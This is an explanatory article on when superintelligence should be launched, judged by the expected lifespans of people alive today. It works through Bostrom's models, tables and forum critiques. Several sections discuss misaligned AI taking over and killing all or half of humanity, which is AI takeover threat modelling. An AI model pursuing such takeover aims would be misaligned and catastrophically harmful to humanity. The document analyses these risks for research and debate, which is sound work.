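# When Should Superintelligence Arrive? The Question from the Standpoint of People Alive Today

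## What is being asked, and what does it mean to count only people alive today?

The optimal timing of superintelligence is a question in the ethics of artificial intelligence. If people could choose when AI far more capable than humans in almost every field came into general use, which date should they choose? The choice is hard because superintelligence might prevent most deaths, but it might also kill everyone.

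The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year. Most of them die of disease and ageing. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could speed up medicine enough to cure those diseases and return old bodies to youthful health, but anyone who died before it arrived would not benefit. It might also kill everyone if its aims conflicted with human survival and nobody could stop it. Estimates of that danger vary widely. Torres cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of annihilation.

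If safety research lowers the danger over time, waiting makes superintelligence safer, but some people will die before it arrives. Bostrom compares this to a patient with advanced heart disease who could have bypass surgery now or wait for a better surgeon. The operation carries its risk all at once, while the risk from the disease is small on any given day but accumulates. Some critics of AI development instead compare it to Russian roulette, in which a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe. Bostrom objects that everyone alive today faces death even if superintelligence is never built.

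### The terms

Writers on timing also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI at roughly the human level. Bostrom chooses not to precisely define AGI or superintelligence, since the models work the same way for both.

The launch is the moment superintelligence goes into full-scale use. There may never be such a moment, because companies release systems one after another and each spreads gradually through the economy. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event to make the tradeoff easier to see, and expects the same considerations to apply to messier cases. But during a gradual rollout people might notice early trouble and stop, which they couldn't do with a one-off launch.

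The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that a launch kills everyone, and p0 is its value if the launch were today. It differs from the chance that the AI is misaligned (pursues aims its makers did not intend), since a misaligned system might leave many people alive. If a launch could kill some people and spare others, p is the share of the population it kills on average. A launch certain to kill half of humanity therefore has the same p as one with an even chance of killing everybody. The total number of years that existing people can expect to live is the same in both cases, although the difference matters greatly to someone who wants humanity to continue.

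The mortality hazard is the yearly rate at which people die, written m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. If the hazard stays constant at m, a person's chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and adding up that chance over all future years gives an expected remaining life of 1/m. A hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, gives 40 years. To get 40, Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result. A hazard of 0.07% a year, about what healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries face, would give roughly 1,400 years.

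A constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, is convenient but unrealistic. It gives a child of five and a woman of 85 the same 40 years of expected remaining life. It gets the average remaining life about right, but over a wait of only a few years it implies roughly three times as many deaths as would really occur. About 62 million of some eight billion people die each year, a rate of about 0.8%. The actual rate is lower because most people are young enough to face very little risk this year, and their risk climbs steeply later.

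Years can also differ in quality. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by how good it is, so ten years at a weight of one half count as five. Timing models use QALYs to allow for the possibility that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer.

Lastly, the rate of safety progress, g, is the fraction by which a year of safety work cuts the catastrophe probability, p. If p is 20% and g is 10%, waiting a year lowers p to 18%. The question is then which delay before launch, called the optimal delay, would give people alive today the most remaining years of life, or the most QALYs, in expectation.

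### Who counts

Counting only people alive today is a large moral assumption. It belongs to a family of positions philosophers call person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people.

The modern discussion goes back to Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answers the common objection that if people ought to increase happiness, they ought to have as many happy children as they can. Narveson replied that duties arise only from effects on people, so whenever someone has a duty, it must be possible to say on whose account. He took "everyone should be as happy as possible" to mean that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, so a couple who stay childless do not break the rule. He imagines a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness is about to rise because a city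 of very happy Martians will soon join the realm. The average rises, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought that the birth of a happy child raises the general happiness only in the king's sense.

Greaves, in *Population axiology*, quotes the 1973 sentence by Narveson that made the position famous: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". John Broome (2005) calls this "the intuition of neutrality", thinks it is the most common intuition people have on the subject, and shares it. Narveson later gave up utilitarianism, and in *Population and Having Children Now* he grants that the existence of people with good lives is normally a good thing, but still denies that anyone benefits from being born.

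On an impersonal view, by contrast, the welfare of possible future people counts whether or not they would exist anyway. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts the impersonal principle "We ought to increase happiness" with "It is better to do what affects people for the better." The simplest impersonal theory, totalism, ranks outcomes by their total well-being.

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives an example in which the two approaches can lead to different choices. A donor with $4,500 can either save a child from malaria, who will then live another 70 years, or raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, that change is worth ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. A donor who simply adds up years will pay to improve humanity's odds. A donor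 with a person-affecting view can save the child instead, on the grounds that nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who do not exist and need never exist.

People who hold person-affecting views disagree about which people matter. For example, they may disagree about whether to count Ada, a girl who will be born in 2045 if the launch happens in 2035.

- Presentists count only people who exist at the time of the choice, so they leave Ada out.
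- Necessitarians count people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Ada counts if she would be born under every launch date on offer.
- Actualists count everyone who ever does exist. Ada counts if the world in fact takes the path that leads to her.

A footnote in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why necessitarians will in practice care about almost no future people. Any choice with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different choices lead to different sets of people. A launch of superintelligence would disturb nearly everybody's daily life, and a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. Somebody will be born in 2045 on most of the available paths, but Ada will almost certainly exist under one launch date at most, so necessitarians leave her out, as presentists do. Bostrom makes an exception for embryos and foetuses. Children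 conceived before the choice affects their parents' lives are presumably another exception, but both groups are small compared with the eight billion people alive today.

Actualism fits the problem less well. Whether Ada will ever exist depends on the launch date, so an actualist's verdict on which date is better can depend on which date people choose. Greaves counts this against the theory.

The timing models in Bostrom use the simplest counting rule, presentism, which counts only the people who exist today. According to Greaves, presentism has few if any serious defenders as a complete theory. The models do not depend on its being true, however, because a necessitarian would reach nearly the same total. Both theories face the objection that they give the far future no weight.

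The models also treat bad lives more simply than many person-affecting views do. Narveson held that parents have a duty not to have a child they can foresee will be miserable, but no duty to have a happy one. On views like this, which Thornley calls asymmetric, a future full of suffering people who are not yet born would count against a launch that led to it. The timing models leave those people out.

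The basic models measure how long and how well existing people would live, which is narrower than what those people value. Bostrom gives the case of an old person with a beloved grandchild, who may prefer a later launch than would be best for their own prospects alone. People may also care about generations they will never meet.

### Where the question came from

Bostrom's 2003 paper is mainly about the impersonal view, on which very long delays can be worth a small gain in safety. Near the end, he briefly considers what would follow for a person-affecting utilitarian. If none of the six billion people then alive had a real prospect of living to enjoy a far more advanced civilisation, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That would be a disaster, but one on the scale of world poverty and disease.

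Bostrom doubted the supposition. Technological forecasters have such a poor record that he thought it unwise to put the chance of a breakthrough in time below, say, 1%. If some people alive today might live for billions of subjective years, even a 1% chance could dominate the sum, provided that extra years do not quickly lose their value. Someone who accepts this has a stronger reason to fear extinction, but also a reason to hurry, since people alive today would live to see the benefits only if progress were fast. Bostrom concluded that such a person must balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. He was already posing the question of the 2026 paper, but without a formula or a date.

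Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly returned to the point. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on part of the book's fourteenth chapter, summarises the remark as saying that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive now are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. The notes add, however, that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies, people who hold this view should fear extinction again.

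Formal models followed, most of them built on impersonal assumptions. Among those Bostrom lists, Binder (2021) weighs the background risk that accumulates while we wait against the one-off risk of superintelligence. The economist Charles Jones (2024) modeled a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. Jones also let the AI reduce ordinary mortality, which brings that model closest to the interests of people alive today.

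The investor Marc Andreessen declared in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder. His claim includes the harm from delay but not the harm from haste, so it cannot by itself determine when superintelligence should arrive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom opens the 2026 paper by responding to that title, saying one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

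### What the 2026 paper leaves out

Future generations are the largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. According to a note at the top of the forum version, Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal side as well, but dropped it to keep the length down and may never get to it. The paper also leaves out other important factors that, according to the same note, would matter in finding the best timeline all things considered.

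Bostrom also separates "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish once they accepted the technology as a premise, from "arcane" ones, and discusses only the mundane. The arcane ones include the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, digital minds with moral status, aliens, trade between superintelligences, theology and the ethics of infinite worlds. Bostrom thinks these matter, but finds them harder to assess and worries that they would obscure simpler points. Including them could also change the calculation, because a person's expected remaining lifespan might then be infinite with or without superintelligence, and comparing expected years would no longer favour either.

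Finally, the calculations assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Nobody has that control, and trying to change the date, such as through a moratorium, has other effects. Bostrom therefore draws no policy recommendation from the models alone.

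## How much risk would an immediate launch be worth?

Suppose people had only two options: launch superintelligence today, or never launch it at all. Bostrom starts with this choice because it is easy to work out. If nobody ever launches, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If somebody launches today, everyone dies at once with probability p, and with probability 1 − p people go on to live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

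(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − p > 1/35, so p must be below about 97%. At p = 50%, a launch gives people 700 years in expectation. At 97% it gives them 42, two more than they would have without a launch. At 98% it gives them 28, so they would do better never to launch.

The limit is so high because a successful launch would give people 35 times as many years of life as they put at risk. A gambler who gets back 35 coins for each coin placed on a winning bet comes out ahead in the long run by winning slightly more than one bet in 35. Humanity would make this bet only once, though. The calculation also counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first, which later models do not.

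This test compares launching today with never launching. A launch could pass it and still be badly timed, because waiting a few years for safer AI might be better than either.

The rule also has a general form, which includes quality of life. If the mortality hazard is m0 and each of the 1/m0 expected years has quality q0, never launching is worth q0/m0. After a successful launch the hazard is m1 and the quality is q1, so success is worth q1/m1. Launching is better if (1 − p) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, or

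p < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the limit is again 97%. Doubling the quality of life raises the limit exactly as much as doubling its length. Bostrom calculates the limit for lives of 1,400 years and for a much smaller gain, in which people live another 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because the underlying processes of ageing remain untreated. The table below gives his figures for both, along with figures for two lengths in between, calculated with the same formula.

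| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit on p if life is as good as now | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Someone who thinks 1,400 years is fanciful but 200 is plausible still gets a limit of 80%. The limit falls to a third only if superintelligence extends human life little more than good medicine might, and even then a large enough improvement in quality of life would raise it again.

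### Where the numbers come from

The 40 years are a rounded average, and rounding them differently would change little: with 50 years, the limit is 96.4%. The constant hazard is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the result here, because when the only options are launching now and never launching, the total depends on the average remaining life and not on who dies when.

The 1,400-year average lifespan assumes that people of every age die at a young adult's rate of 0.07% a year. Bostrom takes that rate from a range of 0.05% to 0.08%, with most of the deaths due to external causes. The ends of the range would give averages of 2,000 and 1,250 years. Some very long lives raise these averages, so at 0.07% a year half of all people would die within about 970 years.

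Bostrom calls the figure conservative. A superintelligence might also prevent many of the infections, accidents and suicides that still kill the young. The figure also leaves out mind uploading, which means running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. With regular backups, an uploaded person could live far longer than 1,400 years.

A reader of the paper's forum version complained that the number looked arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would have served as well. Bostrom agreed that it was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" and said he used it only to show that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of risk, since some opponents of AI had claimed or implied otherwise.

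A life expectancy above 1,400 years would barely affect the launch-now-or-never model, because the limit is already close to 100%. A million years would raise it from 97.1% to 99.996%. A shorter life expectancy could matter much more, and people would live 1,400 years only if no serious new dangers arose for a very long time. Recent death rates for 20-year-olds in rich countries include almost no deaths from wars between great powers or engineered pandemics, and none from an AI that becomes dangerous a century after its launch. If such dangers added 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk of death, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 175 years and the limit would be 77%. If they added 2 points, life expectancy would be about 48 years and the limit would be 17%. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to reduce these dangers by helping to avoid wars and counter new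 bioweapons, and the 97% figure depends on his being largely right.

### A limit of 97% or of 2%

Other people have named far lower limits. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter", which means the highest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. He argued that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that risk.

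Aaronson was giving the risk of extinction that would be reason enough to halt AI, while Bostrom's 97% is the risk at which living people would break even in expected years of life. Someone could accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still agree with Aaronson, because they care whether humanity continues, or because they don't think a thousand more years would be worth 25 times as much as 40.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even Aaronson's 2%. He guesses that the average person would find it crazy to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would not accept even 1%. He has no survey to support this.

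Any such limit also has to cover the whole path to superintelligence. Häggström points out that a developer who accepts a 2% risk for one model could accept it again for the next, and that competitors could do the same. With 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be slightly below one half. Bostrom's model has a single launch, so a company that applied the limit to each new system separately would be misusing it.

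### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Suppose Bostrom's heart patient would live six months without an operation and seventeen and a half years after a successful one. The second figure is 35 times the first, just as 1,400 years is 35 times 40. The formula depends only on this ratio, so it gives the same maximum acceptable risk of death in both cases, 97%. A patient that close to death might well accept that risk. But most people alive today are not months from death, and a failed launch would take decades from them that they have good reason to look forward to.

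In Russian roulette, a player who puts the gun down lives about as long as one who pulls the trigger and survives. The ratio is therefore one, and the highest acceptable p is zero. Which comparison fits better depends largely on what would happen to people if nobody launched. Nearly everyone alive today would still die within a century, so for them surgery is the closer comparison.

In both comparisons, however, the person who decides also bears the risk. Several readers of the forum version objected to the surgery analogy for this reason. One pointed out that a failed launch would also kill everyone else, and asked what parent would take years from their children's lives with such a gamble. Another complained that the analysis replaces the patient with a utilitarian planner who decides when to operate. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis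 of the tradeoffs, and that the analysis doesn't depend on who ought to decide about AI.

Häggström had already offered a comparison that involves other people. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and so would anyone who followed Bostrom's rule, because under that rule a person with 40 years left would accept a risk of death of only about one in four million to save five minutes.

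The taxi case therefore doesn't refute the arithmetic, since superintelligence might offer much more than five minutes. But suppose the driver has a fatal illness, and the only hospital that can cure it will close before the bridge comes down again. The jump might now be a good bet for the driver but a terrible one for three healthy passengers. If the driver stood to gain enough years, jumping could even increase the four people's total expected years of life. Few people would think this entitled the driver to jump without asking the passengers. Häggström notes that the taxi driver at least asks, whereas the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

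### If only some people get the long life

The 97% figure assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the long life. A commenter on the forum version doubted this because elites might capture the therapies, some countries might be excluded, or the treatments might spread slowly. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. The commenter asked whether people would still want to risk everything for that.

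The rule can be adjusted to allow for this. Let a be the share of people who get 1,400 years, and suppose the rest keep their ordinary 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 1,400a + 40(1 − a), and launching raises the overall average if

p < 1 − 40/(1,400a + 40(1 − a))

| Share who get 1,400 years | Average years after a successful launch | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 | 97% |
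| One in two | 720 | 94% |
| One in ten | 176 | 77% |
| One in a hundred | 53.6 | 25% |
| One in a thousand | 41.4 | 3% |

The limit on acceptable risk stays high until very few people have access, because a few extremely long lives can keep the average lifespan high. If only the 3,000 billionaires had access, the limit would be about 0.001%.

Delayed access lowers the limit much less than permanent exclusion does. Suppose the therapies reach everyone still alive 20 years after the launch, and people die at the old rate until then. With a constant hazard of 1/40, about 61% would live to receive them. The average would be about 865 years, and the limit would still be above 95%. The limit would also be higher if the people who miss out on the long life gained something smaller. If one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else got 60, it would be 45% instead of 25%.

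But an average can rise while most people lose. If one person in ten gets the long life and p is 50%, the average rises from 40 years to 88, so the launch passes the test easily. The lucky tenth can expect 700 years, while everyone else can expect 20, half of what they had before. The launch exposes these people to the catastrophe and gives them nothing in return, so any risk is too much for them.

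Whether this matters depends on what people know beforehand. If everyone had the same one-in-ten chance of the long life and nobody could tell who would get it, each person's expectation would be 88 years, and each could favour the launch out of self-interest. In practice, people could make a good guess from their wealth and nationality. Bostrom claims in his working paper that "our individual life expectancy is higher" if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. That follows for a particular person only if they have a good chance of being treated. He mentions that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might benefit more than others, but treats such questions as outside the paper's scope.

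Broad access is a plausible assumption, since superintelligence might make medicine cheap enough to treat everyone. But it is separate from the assumption that alignment succeeds, because an AI could do exactly what its owners wanted while they let most people die at the usual age.

### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's basic model, dying today counts as zero and life after a launch has a positive quality, so the formula cannot represent a future worse than death. Another commenter on the forum version thought this a serious gap. The commenter expected many near misses at alignment to turn out worse than extinction, and worried most that powerful people would align the AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever.

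To include this, let d be the chance that a launch kills everyone and s the chance that it leaves everyone in permanent, inescapable servitude. Suppose servitude is as bad as success is good, so that it counts as −1,400 years. A launch is then worth taking if

(1 − d − s) × 1,400 − s × 1,400 > 40

which simplifies to d + 2s < 97%. One percentage point of servitude uses up as much of the limit as two points of death. Moving a point of probability from success to death costs 14 expected years, while moving it from success to servitude costs 28, because people lose the good outcome and get the bad one as well. With a 10% chance of servitude, the limit on the probability of death falls from 97% to 77%. With a 30% chance it falls to 37%.

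The worst outcome need not be exactly as bad as success is good. If it were k times as bad, each percentage point of s would count as much as 1 + k percentage points of the risk of death. Someone who thinks permanent servitude would be ten times as bad as success is good could accept at most about a 9% chance of it, even if the launch had no chance of killing anyone. The medicine that makes success so valuable also makes servitude worse, because rulers who controlled it could keep their victims alive and suffering for centuries.

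Unequal access makes the problem worse. If only one person in ten shared in the success, a successful launch would be worth an average of 176 years per person, while servitude for everyone would still mean a loss of 1,400 years each. Adding one percentage point to the risk of servitude would then be as bad as adding about nine to the risk of death, and with a 20% chance of death, people could accept no more than about a 6% chance of servitude.

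Commenters disagreed about what the powerful would want, and so about how likely such an outcome is. One argued that rulers would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines did every job better, so the fate of the powerless would depend on whether the rulers were sadistic or merely selfish. In this commenter's view, a mostly selfish ruler might help everybody if it cost almost nothing. The commenter also imagined a comfortable world in which the ruler had brainwashed people into gratitude, and thought it arguably much better than the present one, with so much death and suffering.

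The original commenter replied that the issue was social dominance, not profit, citing kings who made their subjects call them "Your Majesty". Another participant cited humans' treatment of animals as a reason to doubt that a superior species would be benevolent.

If human labour were no longer useful, one historical motive for slavery would disappear, but so would a source of protection, because rulers would no longer need anyone's cooperation. These considerations don't establish how likely servitude is, and none of the commenters offered a probability. In the calculation, a few percent chance of servitude hardly affects the limit if servitude is only as bad as success is good, but it could be enough to rule out a launch if servitude is far worse.

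### If a misaligned AI spares some people

However, a misaligned AI might leave many people alive, so the chance of misalignment that people could tolerate is higher than 97%. Bostrom thinks it is "plausibly as high as 100%" on the model's assumptions.

Bostrom cites several writers who doubt that a takeover would kill everyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

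One argument that people would survive is that an AI with even a slight regard for them could look after them with a tiny fraction of its resources. But that fraction might be large in absolute terms. If sparing the Earth slowed an AI's expansion enough that it lost one galaxy in a billion, that galaxy would contain something like a hundred billion stars, and an AI that cared only slightly about people might not give those up to spare them.

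Suppose Greenblatt's estimate is right and a misaligned launch kills half of all people on average. Whether people could accept a launch that was certain to be misaligned then depends on how long the survivors would live. If they lived for 1,400 years, the average across everyone would be 700, far more than the 40 years people would have without a launch. The break-even point is 80 years for each survivor. So the 100% figure requires a misaligned AI both to spare many people and to leave them living much longer than they do now. If the survivors lived only their usual 40 years, the average would be 20, and the tolerable chance of misalignment would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

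The correction matters more when a successful launch gives people fewer years. If it gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, and a misaligned launch killed half of them and left the rest with 40 years, the highest acceptable risk of misalignment would rise from 33% to 50%.

A lower death toll from misalignment may also be good or bad, depending on how the survivors live. People who live on under an AI that does not share their interests, or under the few humans it obeys, are the most likely to face servitude.

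### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Since p can stand for the share of people a launch kills, another commenter on the forum version imagined a procedure certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 more years per person, against 40 without the procedure, so anyone who judged options by life expectancy alone would have to approve. Nearly 7.8 billion people would die so that 240 million could live longer. The commenter expected almost everyone to find this morally reprehensible.

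The commenter then argued that a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than the certain massacre for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future. The massacre would leave 240 million people to have children and carry on what people value, whereas the launch would very probably leave nobody. So if the massacre is horrible, the launch is horrible too.

The commenter tried to preempt arguments that the massacre is worse than the launch. If choosing who dies seems unfair, a lottery would give everyone the same risk. If splitting up families and friends seems cruel, the lottery could select large groups of people who know one another. If superintelligence would bring benefits besides longer life, the survivors could receive those too. The massacre would still kill 97% of people, and the launch would still be worse for humanity's future.

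Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%. It was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and he said it would be highly misleading to claim that it does. The model leaves out distribution and the declining value of extra years, which is why the paper goes on to other models. Bostrom also saw moral differences between the two cases. Killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the consequences were identical. Some egalitarians would also object to the radically unequal results of a lottery, in which everyone has the same chance but most people die and a few live for centuries.

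The commenter replied that the 97% deal was acceptable under the model, though not to Bostrom, and that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. When people can choose the date, the best launch still carries some risk, which is equivalent to killing some number of people for certain. For instance, if p starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's basic timing model comes when p is still about 32%, which corresponds to killing about 2.5 billion people for certain. The commenter admitted overlooking unequal results but did not think they undermined the argument.

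Equality does favour the launch in one respect. If the launch fails, everyone dies, and if it succeeds with broad access, everyone gains, so people end up equal either way. The massacre creates an enormous gap between the living and the dead. Someone who cares about equal results may therefore prefer the launch, while someone who cares about humanity's survival will prefer the massacre. The rule cannot distinguish the launch from the massacre because it only adds up years.

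The commenter did not address the difference between killing people and letting a technology go ahead. The distinction has some merit, because in the lottery somebody deliberately kills people to obtain the benefit, whereas those who launch a superintelligence hope that nobody will die. But launching is also an act, and a developer who deployed a system knowing that it would probably kill everyone could hardly claim to have merely allowed progress to continue. Hoping for a good outcome also becomes a weaker excuse as p rises.

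## How long should people alive today wait for safer AI?

Besides launching superintelligence today or never launching it, people could wait a while and launch something safer. The basic timing model in Bostrom adds this option. It keeps the mortality hazards at m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and assumes that safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe by the same fraction every year.

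### The model

If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, a launch after t years has a catastrophe probability of p0 × (1 − g)^t. The same curve in continuous form is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

At g = 10%, r is about 0.105. A risk that starts at 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 25% after about six and a half years.

A person's expected remaining life is the sum of the years before the launch and the years after it. Adding up the chance of being alive, e^(−m0·t), from now until the launch gives (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 years. Someone still alive at the launch survives it with probability 1 − p(t) and then lives another 1/m1 years on average. So the expected total is

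E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p(t))/m1

At t = 0 this is just (1 − p0) × 1,400, the value of an immediate launch. To find the best date, differentiate with respect to t:

E′(t) = (e^(−m0·t)/m1) · [m1 + r·p(t) − m0·(1 − p(t))]

The factor in front is always positive, so waiting a little longer helps whenever the bracket is positive. The bracket shrinks as p(t) falls. Once it reaches zero it turns negative and stays negative, so that point is the best time to launch. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for p gives the launch threshold,

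p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

and the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to p* is the optimal delay,

t* = (1/r) · ln(p0/p*)

If p0 is already at or below p*, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the bracket applies to a group of 1,000 people and the risk falls by a tenth each year. About 25 of them die during a year's wait. If a launch today would succeed half the time, 12 or 13 of those 25 would have gone on to the long life without the wait. But waiting also lowers the risk by about five percentage points, which saves around 50 long lives in expectation, so waiting is clearly better. If the risk is only 10%, a year's wait loses 22 or 23 long lives and saves about 10, so people should launch. The losses and gains are equal at a risk of about 19%, where each is roughly 20 long lives. The m1 in the bracket stands for the ordinary year that people live while they wait. It has little effect, because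 1,000 ordinary years are worth less than one life of 1,400 years.

### Starting from 20% and from 50%

At 10% progress a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. If the risk today is 20%, the optimal delay is

ln(0.20/0.1863)/0.1054 = 0.67 years

or about eight months. If the risk today is 50%, it is

ln(0.50/0.1863)/0.1054 = 9.4 years

In both cases people launch at a risk of 18.6%. If the risk started at 99%, they would wait 15.9 years and launch at the same level. The initial risk affects how long people wait but not how much danger they accept, because the decision to launch depends only on the current risk, how fast it is falling and how many people are dying. Above 18.6%, each doubling of the initial risk adds 6.6 years to the wait. If the risk starts below that level, at 5% for example, people launch immediately.

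A threshold of nearly one in five is high. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which considers humanity as a whole, found that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational, and added that selfish actors should be willing to accept larger risks.

Waiting is worth far more in the 50% case than in the 20% case. In the 50% case, an immediate launch would give people an expected 700 years, and a launch after 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die before it. In the 20% case, the best wait raises the expectation from 1,120 years to just under 1,121. People would also lose little by waiting too long in this case. A five-year wait would give them 1,094 years, about 2% below the best result, and would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 12%.

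A commenter on Bostrom's forum post asked whether the launch would ever come, since a model that gives a three-year delay today might give three years again if rerun next year for everyone alive then. The remaining wait gets shorter as long as safety work is succeeding. After one year of 10% progress, a risk of 50% falls to 45%, and the formula gives a wait of 8.4 years instead of 9.4. The launch would be postponed forever only if the risk stayed the same, and in that case the model would not give a finite wait.

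### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom calculated the optimal delay for a wide range of initial risks and rates of progress. The table below gives most of these results, with one entry corrected and the launch threshold added for each rate.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch threshold | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | now | now | now | now | now | never |
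| 0.1% | 93.4% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
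| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The corrected entry is for a 95% risk and 1% progress, where Bostrom's posted table has 14.3 years, the same number as in the cell to its left. A reader who programmed the model noticed that the answer should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result. The mistake doesn't affect Bostrom's general conclusions, but that cell's assumptions are close to those of the strongest pessimists. Someone like Yudkowsky, who puts the danger above 95% and expects little from current safety research, would see a recommended wait less than half as long as the one the model gives.

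Most of the delays are under ten years, and when the risk is low people should usually launch at once. For any starting risk from 20% to 95%, the delay is zero when progress is slowest, rises as progress gets faster, and then falls again. If the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worthwhile even at the start. If progress cuts the risk by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to 5% in the first year and to 0.5% in the second. People should certainly wait in that case, but after 20 months the remaining risk is too small to justify waiting longer.

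Very slow and very fast safety progress both lead to an early launch, but the risk at launch is 50% in the first case and about 1% in the second. The longest waits come in between, when safety work is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to finish. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives the longest delay, about 9.6 years, when progress is around 8% a year. For an initial risk of 20%, the longest delay is about 3.3 years, when progress is around 24% a year.

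The top row assumes no safety progress, so waiting achieves nothing and the results match the launch-now-or-never model. All the results in the table count every year of life equally, no matter how distant or how good it is. Dropping this assumption changes many of the entries.

### How many people die during the wait

The 2.5% hazard overstates how many people would die during a wait, because only about 0.8% of people die each year. The derivation also works with the real death rate, since a successful launch is assumed to give old and young people the same number of years, so the total depends on how many people die during the wait and not on their ages. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% lowers the threshold at 10% progress from 18.6% to 6.4%. People who start at a 20% risk should then wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and those who start at 50% should wait between 19 and 20 years instead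 of 9.4. These waits are somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the wait from a 20% risk is still many times Bostrom's eight months.

The change matters most when the risk is low. Waiting is better than launching at once if r is greater than (m0 − m1)/p0 − m0, where m0 is now the share of people who die in a year. The next table gives this threshold, the slowest yearly progress that would justify any wait.

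| Risk today | Progress needed if 2.5% of people die each year | Progress needed if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 25% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

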